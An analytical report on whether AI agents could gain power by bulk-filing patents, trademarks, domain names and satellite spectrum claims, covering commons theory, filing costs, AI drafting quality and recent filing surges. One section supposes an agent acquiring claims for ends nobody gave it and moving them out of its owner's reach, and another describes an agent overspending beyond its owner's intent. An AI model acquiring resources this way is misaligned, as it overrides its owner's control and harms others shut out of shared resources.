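# AI agents enclosing shared resources through mass registration of legal claims

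## How registers divide up shared resources

People and organizations obtain patents, trademarks, internet domain names and satellite frequencies through registers, which are official or technical lists where an entry gives its holder a right or a place in the queue for one. A claim is any filing or entry that asserts such a right, and in some registers a cheap early claim can shut out all later applicants. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, websites and payments, and it can complete applications around the clock. Could such an agent gain power by filing cheap claims faster than people can check or contest them?

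Enclosure means turning something anyone could use into something one holder can keep others from using. Bulk filing means filing many claims at once or in quick succession, by or for one claimant. People have done both without AI, and the history of each helps show what an AI agent would have to do and where it would fail.

### Why societies grant exclusive rights

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) uses the term common-pool resources for goods such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, where one person's use leaves less for others and exclusion is difficult. She classes knowledge as a public good, because excluding people from it is just as hard but using it doesn't deplete it.

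The four registers cover both resources where one party's use limits another's and resources where it doesn't. Two satellites that transmit to the same place on the same frequency interfere with each other. A domain name can lead to only one holder's site, and a brand name identifies a maker only as long as rival makers don't use it. But a thousand factories can use the same invention at once without getting in each other's way. "Shared resource" here therefore means anything that is open to anyone until somebody makes a valid claim to it.

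The classic argument for exclusive rights to resources that people can use up comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from a 1968 article in *Science*. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from selling it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. If ten herdsmen use the pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 1.5 of damage, the owner bears 0.15 of that damage and gains 0.85 overall, while the group as a whole loses 0.5. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all add animals and the pasture fails. Overuse of a resource from which nobody can exclude anybody is called the tragedy of the commons.

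Hardin proposed limiting access to shared resources. For crowded national parks, he listed sale as private property, auction, merit, lottery, and first come, first served as options, and called them "all objectionable." Registers mostly use first come, first served, though patent offices also apply a test of merit. An office can run a queue without judging who deserves what, but a queue rewards speed, so fast automated filing matters more in a register than it would in a lottery with one ticket per person.

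Ostrom showed that Hardin's herdsmen are a special case. In her laboratory experiments, people took too much from a common pool when they were isolated and anonymous, but overharvested less when they could talk to each other. Field studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests in many countries also cast doubt on the idea that governments always protect a resource better than its users do. So a commons can survive without private owners if its users know one another and can make rules. This is harder in a worldwide register, whose users are mostly strangers.

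### Enclosure of land and of ideas

In medieval England, farmers worked scattered strips in large open fields and grazed animals on common land. Landowners later consolidated these holdings into separate hedged fields, at first by agreement and from the 1750s mostly by Act of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* counts over 5,200 enclosure Bills between 1604 and 1914, covering about 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) estimates that enclosure by Act raised wheat yields by 45% in parishes where the decision to enclose depended on the chances of getting an Act through Parliament, and by about a quarter of that in the average parish. It also finds that land became much more unequally divided, and its results do not suggest that the older collective arrangements had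 managed the land efficiently.

James Boyle, a law professor at Duke University, saw the same thing happening to knowledge. In *Fencing off ideas* (2002) he described a new enclosure of the "commons of the mind", in which patents and similar rights spread to business methods, gene sequences and collections of facts. The title of a longer article, *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003), gave this movement its usual name. Boyle mainly argued that the overgrazing argument does not apply to knowledge, because using a text or a gene sequence does not wear it out. The remaining argument, about incentives, is that few people will pay to develop an invention if anyone can copy it for nothing. Boyle accepted that this has some force but denied that cheaper copying automatically calls for stronger rights, since the same technology also enlarges the market and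 makes illicit copies easier to find. He put the burden of proof on those who want to extend the rights.

Both of these enclosures went through lawmakers or judges. The English route was also slow. According to Heldring and colleagues, the landowners of a parish drafted a Bill and paid much of the cost in advance, and a committee of Members of Parliament checked the draft against a long list of requirements before the vote. Owners of three quarters of the land by value had to be in favour, although they could then overrule small owners who objected. Bills failed, often on points of detail. An agent filing in bulk would not need a new law or the support of a majority of neighbours, because it would be requesting rights that already exist. However, most of these rights can lapse, unlike ownership of the enclosed fields.

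### The life of a claim

To make a claim, the claimant files an application describing what the right should cover. The day the office receives it usually becomes the priority date, which is used to decide which of two competing claims came first. This gives the claimant an advantage before any official reads the application, because later applicants have to work around it or wait to see whether it succeeds.

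The next step is examination, in which an official checks that a claim meets the legal conditions before a right is granted. The depth of this check varies a great deal. A patent examiner searches the prior art, meaning everything publicly known before the priority date, for anything that shows the invention is not new. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that keeps the world's register of satellite frequencies, makes a more limited check. Its Radiocommunication Bureau checks that a request is complete and fits the international table of which services may use which bands. It then publishes the request so that governments whose own systems might suffer interference can respond.

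Many registers have a period of this kind, in which outsiders do part of the checking, so it matters how the rules treat silence. For several kinds of satellite coordination, including coordination between systems in low orbit, the ITU treats a government that has not replied within four months as unaffected. This sensibly prevents one slow ministry from holding up everyone else, but it assumes that the ministry can read the requests it receives. If thousands of requests came in, a small office could lose its chance to object to the few that mattered.

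If the claim passes, the office enters it in the register and the holder can exclude others, within legal limits. Holders of patents, trademarks and domain names must renew them, and some registers also impose a use requirement, under which a claim lapses unless its holder uses the resource by a deadline. Rivals can challenge a right by asking the office, an arbitrator or a court to cancel or transfer it. The challenger has to find the bad claim, gather the evidence and pay for the case. Unless it lapses or is cancelled earlier, a right ends when its term expires or the holder stops renewing it.

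Claims in the satellite register lapse if they are not used within seven years. In December 2024, ITU sent governments a list of networks whose seven-year period would end in the second half of 2025, and reminded them that the Bureau would cancel any that were not in use and properly notified by then (ITU 2024). The Bureau had apparently received notifications for some 50 of these networks and none for about 180. The 180 included LightSail 2, a solar-sail spacecraft that flew in 2019, so not all of them were empty claims. Still, the list gives some idea of how many filings can sit in a queue for years without reaching the final register. A government cannot restart the seven years by submitting the same network again. According to ITU's *FAQ*, a second request under the same name and at the same orbital position counts as a modification, and only newly added frequency bands get a new seven-year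 period.

### Four registers compared

The table gives the usual rules. National laws differ in detail, particularly for trademarks and for domain names that end in a country code.

| Register | What the claim covers | Who may file | What decides priority | Who checks, and when | How the holder loses the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | A new product or process, as defined in numbered patent claims | The inventor, or a person or firm that has taken over the inventor's rights | The filing date, or that of an earlier application for the same invention made within the previous year | A patent examiner, before grant; an office tribunal or court afterwards, if someone brings a challenge | The term ends, normally 20 years after filing; the holder stops renewing; a tribunal or court finds the patent invalid |
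| Trademarks | A name, logo or other sign, for listed goods or services | A person or firm; some countries require use or a genuine intention to use | Usually the filing date; in the United States, earlier use in trade can prevail | An examiner, before registration; owners of earlier marks can oppose | The holder stops renewing, or leaves the mark unused for several years; an office or court cancels it |
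| Domain names | One exact string under an ending such as .com | Almost anyone, through a company called a registrar; some endings have conditions | The moment of registration | Software, which checks that the name is free; an arbitration panel or court, only after a complaint | The holder stops renewing; a panel or court orders transfer or cancellation |
| Satellite spectrum | The use of stated frequencies from a stated orbit | National governments, for themselves or for an operator | The date on which the ITU receives the request for coordination | The ITU's Bureau, on receipt and again before recording; affected governments in between | The Bureau cancels frequencies that are not in use and notified within seven years |

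Domain name registration is the most open of the four systems. Registrants of ordinary .com names don't have to state a purpose or use the name, so correction depends on somebody noticing and complaining. A trained examiner reads a patent claim before it becomes enforceable, but a successful applicant can generally leave the invention unused for two decades. Trademark law accepts filings from a wide range of claimants and relies more on the rule that unused marks can later be cancelled.

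Access to the satellite register is the most restricted, because a private company, however well automated, needs a government to submit its request. The current rules, in ITU's *Non-geostationary-satellite networks (Non-GSO)*, start the seven-year period on the day the Bureau receives a request for coordination, and in certain bands they add milestones for putting a large constellation into service. Some satellite systems are not subject to coordination, and ITU recognises no priority date for them. Filing early still helps these systems a little, since the government can then notify the frequencies for recording sooner.

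The same burst of filings would have different effects depending on the register. At a domain registry, the claims would take effect within seconds. At a patent office, they would join a queue for examination. The satellite register would receive them only if a national authority agreed to send them.

### Too many owners

Exclusive rights can prevent the overuse that Hardin described, but they can also cause underuse. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, the property scholar Michael Heller (1998) asked why so many Moscow shops stood empty after the end of communism while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. His explanation was that several bodies held rights over the same premises, and any one of them could block a tenant. In an anticommons, too many owners can exclude others from a resource, so it tends to be underused. Combining their rights can be slow and expensive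 even when everyone would gain from a deal. Heller concluded that governments creating new property should consider what each bundle of rights contains, as well as whether the title is clear.

Underuse often leaves no visible evidence, unlike overgrazing, which leaves bare ground. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller's later overview of anticommons terms in *Wealth of the Commons*, gives the example of drug research that dozens of patent owners might be blocking: "Innovators don't advertise the lifesaving cures they abandon." Bulk filing is hard to study for the same reason. An analyst can count the claims in a register, but there are few records of the products and services that people gave up because of those claims.

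Whether mass filing produces an anticommons depends on who ends up holding the claims. If one agent files ten thousand claims for one owner, a business that needs access has to bargain only with that owner. The danger is then the ordinary monopoly risk of a high price or a refusal, and the arrangement could give somebody power. If a hundred agents each file a hundred claims for a different owner, no owner is dominant, but the business may need a licence from every one of them. This could do a great deal of damage without making anyone powerful, so a register filled with such scattered claims is poor evidence that an AI system has been accumulating anything.

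### Who is behind a filing

A register entry looks much the same whether a lawyer or a program typed it, and it normally names a person, a company or a government as the holder. Three quite different situations can produce such an entry.

In the simplest case, a person decides to file and uses AI to do the work. An applicant might have a language model draft fifty patent applications, or use one to generate every plausible misspelling of a competitor's name and then register them all. The intention is human throughout, and AI only makes filing faster and cheaper. There are documented cases of people and firms filing in bulk like this.

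In the second situation, an owner delegates a goal to an agent, and the agent files claims to achieve it. For example, if an agent with a payment card is told to protect a new product before its launch, it might register the product's name under three hundred domain endings and apply for trademarks in forty countries. The owner may never have thought of domain names and might be appalled by the bill. But the filings serve a goal the owner chose, and any fault lies in its loose wording or a missing spending limit.

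In the third situation, an agent files claims for ends that nobody gave it. It might acquire them because they would be useful for almost anything it did later, or because training left it with an aim its developers did not intend. Enclosure that begins this way is a hypothesis, and a register full of machine-written applications does not support it, because the other two situations would produce the same applications.

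It can be hard to tell whether an agent is acquiring claims for its owner or for ends of its own. An owner who tells an agent to maximise a company's long-term value has authorised almost any acquisition, so the agent could build up a large stock of patents without any hidden aim. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the register: the agent's instructions, its record of actions, and above all what it does when the instructions change. If it stops filing once its owner withdraws the goal, it was probably serving that goal. If it keeps filing, or moves the claims out of the owner's reach, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as delegation.

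## What bulk filing costs and what AI changes

Every claim costs money to file, whether a person or an AI agent decides to file it. For patents, the largest cost of filing used to be the lawyer's fee for writing the application. AI can now write one for a few dollars, so the official fee has become almost the entire cost.

### When a claim is worth filing

A simple condition describes when filing pays on average:

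p × v > d + f + u

- p is the chance that the claim survives examination and any later challenge.
- v is the value of a surviving claim to its holder, from sales, licences or keeping a rival out.
- d is the cost of drafting the claim.
- f is the official fee for filing and examination.
- u is the cost of upkeep, including renewal fees and the cost of meeting any use requirement.

Domain names are the simplest example. Squatting means registering a name or slot to sell it to someone who would use it, or to keep it from them. Suppose a squatter pays $15 for a domain name, has nothing to draft, and has a 2% chance of selling the name for $1,000 within the year. The expected revenue is $20, which is $5 more than the name cost. A squatter who buys a thousand such names can expect to sell about 20 of them and make a $5,000 profit.

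The model treats v as fixed, although the thousandth claim in a field may be worth much less than the first, or more if it completes a set of claims surrounding a competitor's product. It omits the costs of coming up with an invention to describe and of suing infringers. It assigns no value to claims that eventually fail, though a pending application can worry a rival for years. It also includes only the claimant's gains and losses, so a filing can satisfy the condition and still do more harm than good.

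### A thousand patent applications

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) charges $2,000 for an ordinary patent application, made up of $350 to file it, $770 to search the prior art and $880 to examine it (*Current fee schedule*). A successful applicant pays another $1,290 when the patent issues, and $14,470 in three later instalments to keep it for the full term. USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) raised the routine fees, and *The USPTO's 2026 Fee Schedule* (Thrift, 2026), a budgeting guide for small firms, still listed the amounts above in August 2026.

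Hiring a lawyer to draft an application costs far more than the entry fee. *Patent fees*, a page on the online legal marketplace UpCounsel, puts the cost of an ordinary application at $5,000 to $16,000 or more through filing. *Patentformer* (Mudhiganti, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an older average of over $10,000 for a moderately complex patent. The example below uses $10,000.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so the cost of an AI draft depends on how much text the model produces. Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures*, found that a sample of 9,433 granted patents averaged 11,207 tokens each. If a model generates 50 times that many tokens while reasoning and revising, at an assumed price of $30 per million, the draft costs about $17, rounded up to $20 in the example.

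| Cost of 1,000 applications | Attorney drafts | AI drafts | AI drafts, small-entity fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $10,000,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Filing, search and examination | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $730,000 |
| Total | $12,000,000 | $2,020,000 | $750,000 |
| Official fees as share of total | 17% | 99% | 97% |

The last column applies the discount for "small entities", which include most small businesses. "Micro entities" pay even less, $400 per application, but they must pass a test of income or university affiliation and, as Thrift notes, a test of filing history. That makes the micro discount a poor fit for bulk filing. The penalty for falsely claiming either status is at least three times the underpayment.

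The condition gives the lowest p at which filing is profitable. An applicant owes the issue and maintenance fees (u) only if the application succeeds, so the more exact condition for patents is p × (v − u) > d + f. The table below assumes that the holder pays the issue fee and the first maintenance fee, which total $3,440 at the full rate and $1,376 at the small-entity rate, and lets the patent lapse about eight years after grant.

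| Value of a surviving patent | Attorney draft | AI draft | AI draft, small-entity fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Never pays | 31% | 8.7% |
| $50,000 | 26% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| $200,000 | 6.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

If a patent is worth $50,000, a claimant who pays an attorney needs a better than one-in-four chance of success to break even, while one who uses AI needs about a one-in-23 chance. Making the AI draft free would lower the AI user's threshold only from 4.34% to 4.30%, so any further deterrent has to come from a higher fee or a lower chance of success (p).

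The law professor John Villasenor pointed out in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* (2024) that professional fees usually make up the largest part of the cost of an application, and that official fees may dominate once a claimant automates the drafting. He also found that splitting a long provisional application into shorter ones can lower the fees. A provisional application is an optional first filing that the office does not examine but that can secure a priority date if a full application follows within twelve months. At the current full rate, it costs $325, plus $450 for every 50 sheets beyond the first 100, so one provisional of 200 sheets costs $1,225, while two of 100 sheets cost $650 in total.

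Provisional applications make speculation much cheaper. A small entity could file a thousand AI-drafted provisionals for $150,000, watch the market for a year, and turn the 20 most promising into full applications for another $14,600 in fees. The total is less than a quarter of the $750,000 that a thousand full applications would cost. The other 980 provisionals lapse, and the claimant loses only the early filing dates for inventions that did not prove worth pursuing.

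The cost of human review, which is part of d, has not fallen as far. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that under USPTO guidance from 2024, practitioners who use AI must still check the accuracy of what they submit. If an attorney charged $400 to review each draft for an hour, review would add $400,000 to the cost of a thousand applications, 20 times the cost of generating the text. A claimant who skips the review saves that money but probably lowers p.

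### How well AI drafts

Cheap drafts are of little use if examiners reject them all. The most favourable recent account of AI drafting quality comes from current and former counsel at Google and Meta. They said at a conference in October 2026 that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-written patent applications better than human-written ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Both companies develop AI and file many patents, so their lawyers know the tools well but are not neutral judges of them.

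A controlled experiment supports this, though it tested lawyers working with AI rather than AI alone. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months, and 91 completed the full protocol. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Nordqvist reports that access to AI raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety. If the scores follow a bell curve, the later gain would move a draft from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. When the lawyers later reviewed an application without AI, the gains went mainly to those with at least seven years' experience, and junior lawyers showed none on average. Google funded the study, and the firms already drafted patents for the company.

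*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) tested patent drafting with little human help. Several AI set-ups and one skilled human drafter turned ten scientific reports into more than a hundred patent drafts. A separate language model scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities, and most of the AI set-ups scored higher than the human. The scoring model's comments also helped the drafting system improve. Over four rounds of revision, a fast, cheap setting rose from 5.43 to 6.71, almost level with a much more expensive setting that revised without such comments.

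However, when Koike-Akino and colleagues asked a patent attorney to score 22 of the drafts, the attorney's overall marks were 1.85 points lower on average. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83 for the quality of the figures, but only 0.10 for the strength of the patent claims and 0.04 for how well the application would stand up to an examiner. The last two matter most for p. An agent that rewrote its applications until an AI judge approved of them could end up with thousands that look better but are no more likely to lead to a valid patent.

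Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite granted patents as short, plain accounts of the kind an inventor might give a lawyer, then asked other models to turn these back into full applications. GPT-5, the strongest general model in the test but well behind the current ones, scored 91 out of 100 for its patent claims and 85 for its descriptions, as judged by another model. A group of cooperating AI agents built on smaller, freely available models scored 87 and 85, so a claimant could run a fairly good drafting system without sending anything to an AI company. The test made one hard part of drafting easier, because every account came from an invention that had already earned a patent and contained all the necessary technical detail.

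Older AI tools made more mistakes than people when drafting patents. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared 80 human-written patents with 80 AI-written ones for the same inventions. The human-written patents averaged 7.1 defects each, while those from the two AI tools averaged 9.0 and 12.1. People mostly made typing mistakes and other small slips. The tools made about six times as many serious errors, such as contradictions between the patent claims and the description. The researchers work for Patsnap, which sells the better of the two tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

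Mark Summerfield, who writes the Australian blog Patentology, is much more pessimistic about applicants who use AI without a professional. In *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), he argued that a chatbot can turn a list of parts into a plausible patent claim but typically cannot explain how to build something truly new, which a valid application must do. It also fails to prepare fallback positions in case an examiner finds conflicting prior art. The applicant doesn't notice these gaps and cannot fill them later without losing the original priority date. Stanford University's *Patent disclosures in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and her co-authors found that AI drafting worsens existing problems with how well patents explain their inventions.

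Summerfield and the company lawyers may both be right. An expert with a good tool can spot a missing explanation, but a first-time applicant with a free chatbot probably can't. Models have also improved a great deal since December 2025. But quality scores measure p only indirectly, and none of these studies tracked how many of its AI drafts became patents after examination.

Past failure rates for people who file without a lawyer give a rough substitute. In 2017, Summerfield examined Australian records and found that nearly 80% of self-filed standard applications had produced nothing of value, and over 90% of self-filed provisionals had led to no further action. If unsupervised AI drafts do no better than those standard applications, p is about 0.2. Filing is then worthwhile for any patent worth more than about $13,500 at the full US fee, or about $5,100 at the small-entity fee.

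Suppose that an attorney's draft has a p of 0.7 and the patent would be worth $50,000. The attorney's draft then yields an expected profit of about $20,600, against $7,300 for the AI draft, so an inventor with one good invention should still hire the attorney. A bulk filer with a fixed budget would do better with AI drafts, because the $12 million that pays for a thousand attorney drafts would pay for 5,940 AI drafts, with a combined expected profit of about $43 million instead of $21 million. To earn that profit, the filer would need 5,940 separate inventions that would each be worth $50,000 as a patent, and it is likely to run out of good ideas long before it has spent the budget.

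### Filing a claim and removing one

The table below compares the cost of obtaining a claim with the cost of contesting it. The patent and trademark amounts are the USPTO's current full-rate fees. The domain and satellite amounts are only rough, since domain prices vary by registrar and satellite prices depend on the size of the filing. All four rows exclude the cost of lawyers and engineers.

| Register | Entry fee | Upkeep | Official cost of a challenge |
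|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (US) | $2,000, plus $1,290 on issue | $14,470 over the full term | $6,775 or $13,545 for a reexamination; $51,875 for a full inter partes review |
| Trademarks (US) | $350 per class of goods or services, plus $150 if use begins after filing | $325 per class in the sixth year; $650 per class every ten years | $400 per class for a petition based on non-use; $600 per class for an opposition or cancellation |
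| Domain names (.com) | About $10 to $20 | The same again each year | About $1,500 for an arbitration complaint covering up to five names |
| Satellite spectrum | Up to tens of thousands of Swiss francs | No yearly fee, but the operator has to launch within seven years | No fee for a government to object |

AI lowers the cost of filing mainly for patents. A trademark application needs little more than a name and a list of goods, and a domain name needs no drafting at all, so simple scripts could already file both in bulk. A satellite filing needs technical data that AI can help prepare, but the claimant still needs a government's backing and a launch.

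Patents also have the largest dollar gap between the cost of filing and the cost of removal. Inter partes review is a trial-like procedure in which the USPTO's appeal board reconsiders a patent at a rival's request. For up to 20 patent claims, the rival pays $23,750 to request the review and another $28,125 if the board agrees to hold it. The total is nearly 26 times the cost of an AI-drafted application at the full fee, and 69 times the cost for a small entity. USPTO gives small entities a discount on filing but none on these review fees, so a small firm pays as much as a large one to challenge a patent. Taking a thousand patents through review would cost $51.9 million in fees alone.

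Nobody has to challenge all thousand patents, because a manufacturer cares only about those that cover its own products, and most bulk filings will cover nobody's. A patent owner who wants to enforce a claim also has to pay for a lawsuit. Still, the cost of a challenge protects weak patents. If an owner asks for $20,000 and a review costs $51,875 plus legal fees, even a manufacturer that is sure of winning saves money by paying the owner. Part of v therefore comes from the cost of a challenge rather than the invention.

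Before a patent is granted, outsiders have the cheaper option of sending prior art to the examiner for a $195 fee. But they have to notice the application first, and bulk filing makes that harder.

Removing a US patent may be getting harder. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, several lawmakers expressed concern about increased denials of patent reviews, according to Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power*. In July, the USPTO proposed requiring anyone who requests reexamination of someone else's patent to name every party with a real interest in the request. McDermott (2026) reports in *Commenters Split on USPTO Proposal to Require RPI Disclosure for Reexams* that the 26 public comments were sharply divided. Disclosure can help a patent owner answer a challenge, but it may deter companies that fear retaliation from making one.

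### How a flood of filings weakens examination

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it can depend on how many other people file. Imagine an office with a million examiner hours a year and 50,000 applications, which leaves 20 hours for each. If bulk filers send in another 50,000 and the office hires nobody, each application gets 10 hours. Examiners with less time to search will miss more prior art, so weak applications have a better chance of being granted. If p rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the lowest patent value at which an AI-drafted application is worth filing falls from about $13,500 to $11,500. Bulk filing therefore makes further bulk filing more attractive, which we call the congestion effect.

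The best evidence that examiner time matters comes from two law professors, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), they used the USPTO's promotion rules as a natural experiment. The office gives examiners less time per application as they rise through the pay grades, and a senior examiner gets roughly half the hours of a junior one for the same kind of invention. Using data on more than a million applications, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions and accounted for their growing experience. After a promotion cut their time, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

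*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) puts the average review of a patent application at about 19 hours, spread over several years. It estimates that giving examiners more time would save more in later litigation and other costs than it would add to the office's budget. This contradicts an influential argument by the law professor Mark Lemley that thorough examination is wasteful because so few patents matter commercially. Lemley's argument depends on courts and rivals dealing with the few bad patents that do matter, which becomes harder as the number of patents grows.

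Frakes and Wasserman studied changes in the time that individual examiners received, not a flood of applications. A flood would not automatically cut the hours for each application, because the USPTO sets them by rule according to the technology and the examiner's grade. It would more likely lengthen the queue first. Managers might then shorten the time allowances to reduce the queue, which would raise p. The longer queue would also extend the head start that a priority date gives.

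More applications also bring in more fees, which could pay for more examiners. David Kappos, who ran the USPTO from 2009 to 2013, told Congress that the office gets no net money from taxpayers and is funded entirely by user fees. But changing those fees generally takes about two years (Kappos 2026, *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*). In the 2009 downturn, before the office could set its own fees, falling income forced it to freeze hiring. By May 2010, it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine. An agent with enough money could file thousands of applications in the time it takes to train one new examiner.

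AI could also help examiners by finding in minutes the prior art that now takes them hours to find. If search improves as fast as drafting, p might not rise. The effect would differ in the other registers. A .com registry has no examiners to overload, and at the ITU much of the strain would fall on the governments that review requests.

A patent granted only because the examiner was rushed is easier to overturn later, so a hurried grant is not quite the same as a higher p. The patent still stands if nobody thinks a challenge is worth paying for.

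## Patent applications filed in bulk

A patent application starts to help its owner and hinder others years before an examiner decides whether to grant it. These early benefits cost little more than the filing fee, so a claimant might file in bulk even if it expected examiners to reject most of the applications.

### What an applicant gets before any patent

In some countries, including the United States and Australia, an applicant can begin with a provisional application, which holds a priority date for twelve months. During that year the applicant can look for investors or customers without worrying that a rival's later filing will take priority. Rivals usually don't know about the provisional because, as Villasenor explains, its text normally becomes public only if a later application relies on it. A claimant who files in bulk can therefore drop most of its provisionals without leaving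 a public trace of them.

Patent offices generally publish a full application about 18 months after its priority date, even if no examiner has looked at it. The text then becomes prior art, so nobody else can patent what it describes, even if the applicant abandons the application. The application also counts against competing applications filed while it was still secret. If one company files in January and another files for the same invention in October, the second company may spend nine months developing its product before the first application is published the following July and it learns that it filed too late.

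In the United States, if a patent issues with substantially the same patent claims as the published application, its owner can also demand a reasonable royalty from anyone who used the invention after publication and actually knew about the application.

After filing, an applicant can still rewrite the patent claims as long as the original description supports them. US applicants can also file "continuations", which attach new patent claims to the old description and keep its priority date. A competitor who reads a published application can therefore tell roughly how much the applicant could end up owning, but not exactly what the eventual patent will cover. Villasenor thinks that buyers of an AI-written portfolio might value the option to file continuations more than almost anything else in it.

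Japan lets applicants put off the decision for even longer. The Japan Patent Office (JPO) examines an application only on request, and the applicant has three years from filing to make the request. Of 287,747 applications from 2020, 217,585 went on to a request for examination and 177,694 had become patents by March 2026, according to the office's yearly status report (JPO, 2026). About a quarter never reached an examiner, but they could still worry competitors for three years and, once published, stop others from patenting the same thing. After a request, the first response takes 9.1 months on average, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), so an application can go almost four years without an examiner's opinion. Competitors can request the examination themselves, but then they have to pay the fee.

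### Why a pending application can deter rivals

Suppose a company expects to make $300,000 from a new product. It finds a pending application with a 20% chance of becoming a patent that would cost it $1 million in royalties or redesign. The expected cost is $200,000, so the product is still worth making. Then it finds a second application, with the same odds and potential cost, on a different part of the product. This raises the expected cost to $400,000, and the company drops the project. At the full US fee, two AI-drafted applications cost their owner about $4,000, and both may later fail.

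Pending applications can deter a company from making a product only if the company finds them and takes them seriously. Many companies don't look. One that does might learn from a patent attorney that the applications are hopeless, or it might design around them. Most applications in a bulk filing will also describe things that nobody wants to make. It is hard to say how often companies drop products because of pending applications, since, as Heller observed about abandoned drugs, they rarely announce what they gave up.

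### Where filings have risen

Several patent offices have recorded sharp increases in filings since the start of 2025. In the table below, the Australian figures come from Patentology, the Japanese ones from JPO's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026), the Korean one from Asia Business Daily's *Intellectual Property Office Reports Record-High January IP Filings*, and the US one from testimony by the USPTO's director, John Squires (2026). None of these counts separates applications written with AI's help from the rest.

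| Filings | Period | Number | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, provisionals filed without an attorney | January to October 2025 | 2,563 | +158% |
| Australia, standard applications | January to October 2025 | 22,420 | −9.5% |
| Japan, patent applications | December 2025 | 82,188 | +169% |
| Japan, requests for examination | December 2025 | 19,914 | +6% |
| Korea, patent applications | January 2026 | 23,365 | +45% |
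| United States, new applications | Fiscal year 2025 | 475,233 | +2% |

In Australia, self-filed provisional patent applications rose from 993 to 2,563 and overtook those filed by attorneys for the first time in at least three decades. Mark Summerfield, who compiled the figures, could think of only one plausible explanation, cheap and widely available generative AI, though this is an inference from the timing. He could not tell whether people were using chatbots only to write up their own inventions or to come up with the inventions as well. He found no published standard application from the previous year that looked AI-drafted, but most of the self-filed ones were still too recent to be public.

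Most of the Australian increase came from small applicants rather than bulk filers. Some 1,470 people and companies that had not appeared on any application since 2010 accounted for 2,144 of the provisionals, or about one and a half each. The five most active self-filers submitted 48, 25, 24, 22 and 20, together about 5% of the total. The most active individuals covered varied subjects, including quantum technology, digital security and energy, sometimes in combination. This many small applicants could clutter the register without any of them gaining much power. Few self-filed provisionals proceed beyond that stage, and the surge has hardly reached examiners so far. Self-filed standard applications rose from 373 to 559, but total standard applications fell by more than 2,300 because attorneys filed fewer.

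The Japanese surge is far larger and much harder to explain. The JPO received about 51,600 more patent applications in December 2025 than in December 2024, roughly equal to the increase for the entire year. Neither the office's statistics nor the commentary on Mondaq, which calls it an "unusual surge", identifies a filer or a cause. The status report shows that the year's whole increase came from applications made directly in Japan, while those arriving through the international patent treaty fell slightly. University filings stayed flat. This points towards Japanese companies or individuals, but it doesn't show whether one applicant or thousands were responsible, or whether they used AI. The applicants' names should start to become public around June 2027, 18 months after filing.

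Examination requests rose by only 6.2% in December, and by 1.0% over the last quarter of 2025, according to a separate JPO summary. It is too early to know whether whoever filed the applications wants patents, because most requests in any month concern older applications and the December filers have until December 2028 to make theirs. If they request examination as often as applicants did in 2020, the extra filings will eventually lead to about 39,000 requests, or two months' normal work for the office. If very few requests arrive, the filers probably wanted early filing dates, or wanted to stop others from patenting the same things.

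WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts 2,985 patent families on generative AI from SoftBank, a Japanese technology and investment group. A patent family is the set of applications, often in several countries, that cover one invention. SoftBank filed nearly all of these families in 2023, and they were published in 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 1,083 families, and OpenAI had 35 filings. SoftBank's applications largely account for the rise in Japan's generative AI patent families from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025.

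However, generative AI didn't necessarily write the patent applications that are about it. WIPO links SoftBank's filings to the company's turn towards AI as a business, but doesn't say how SoftBank drafted them. Summerfield relays reports that SoftBank was filing about five times as many applications as Canon, in second place, and that AI was probably a factor. It is reasonable to suspect so, but the reports don't establish that AI drafted the 2023 applications, let alone that SoftBank was behind the December 2025 surge.

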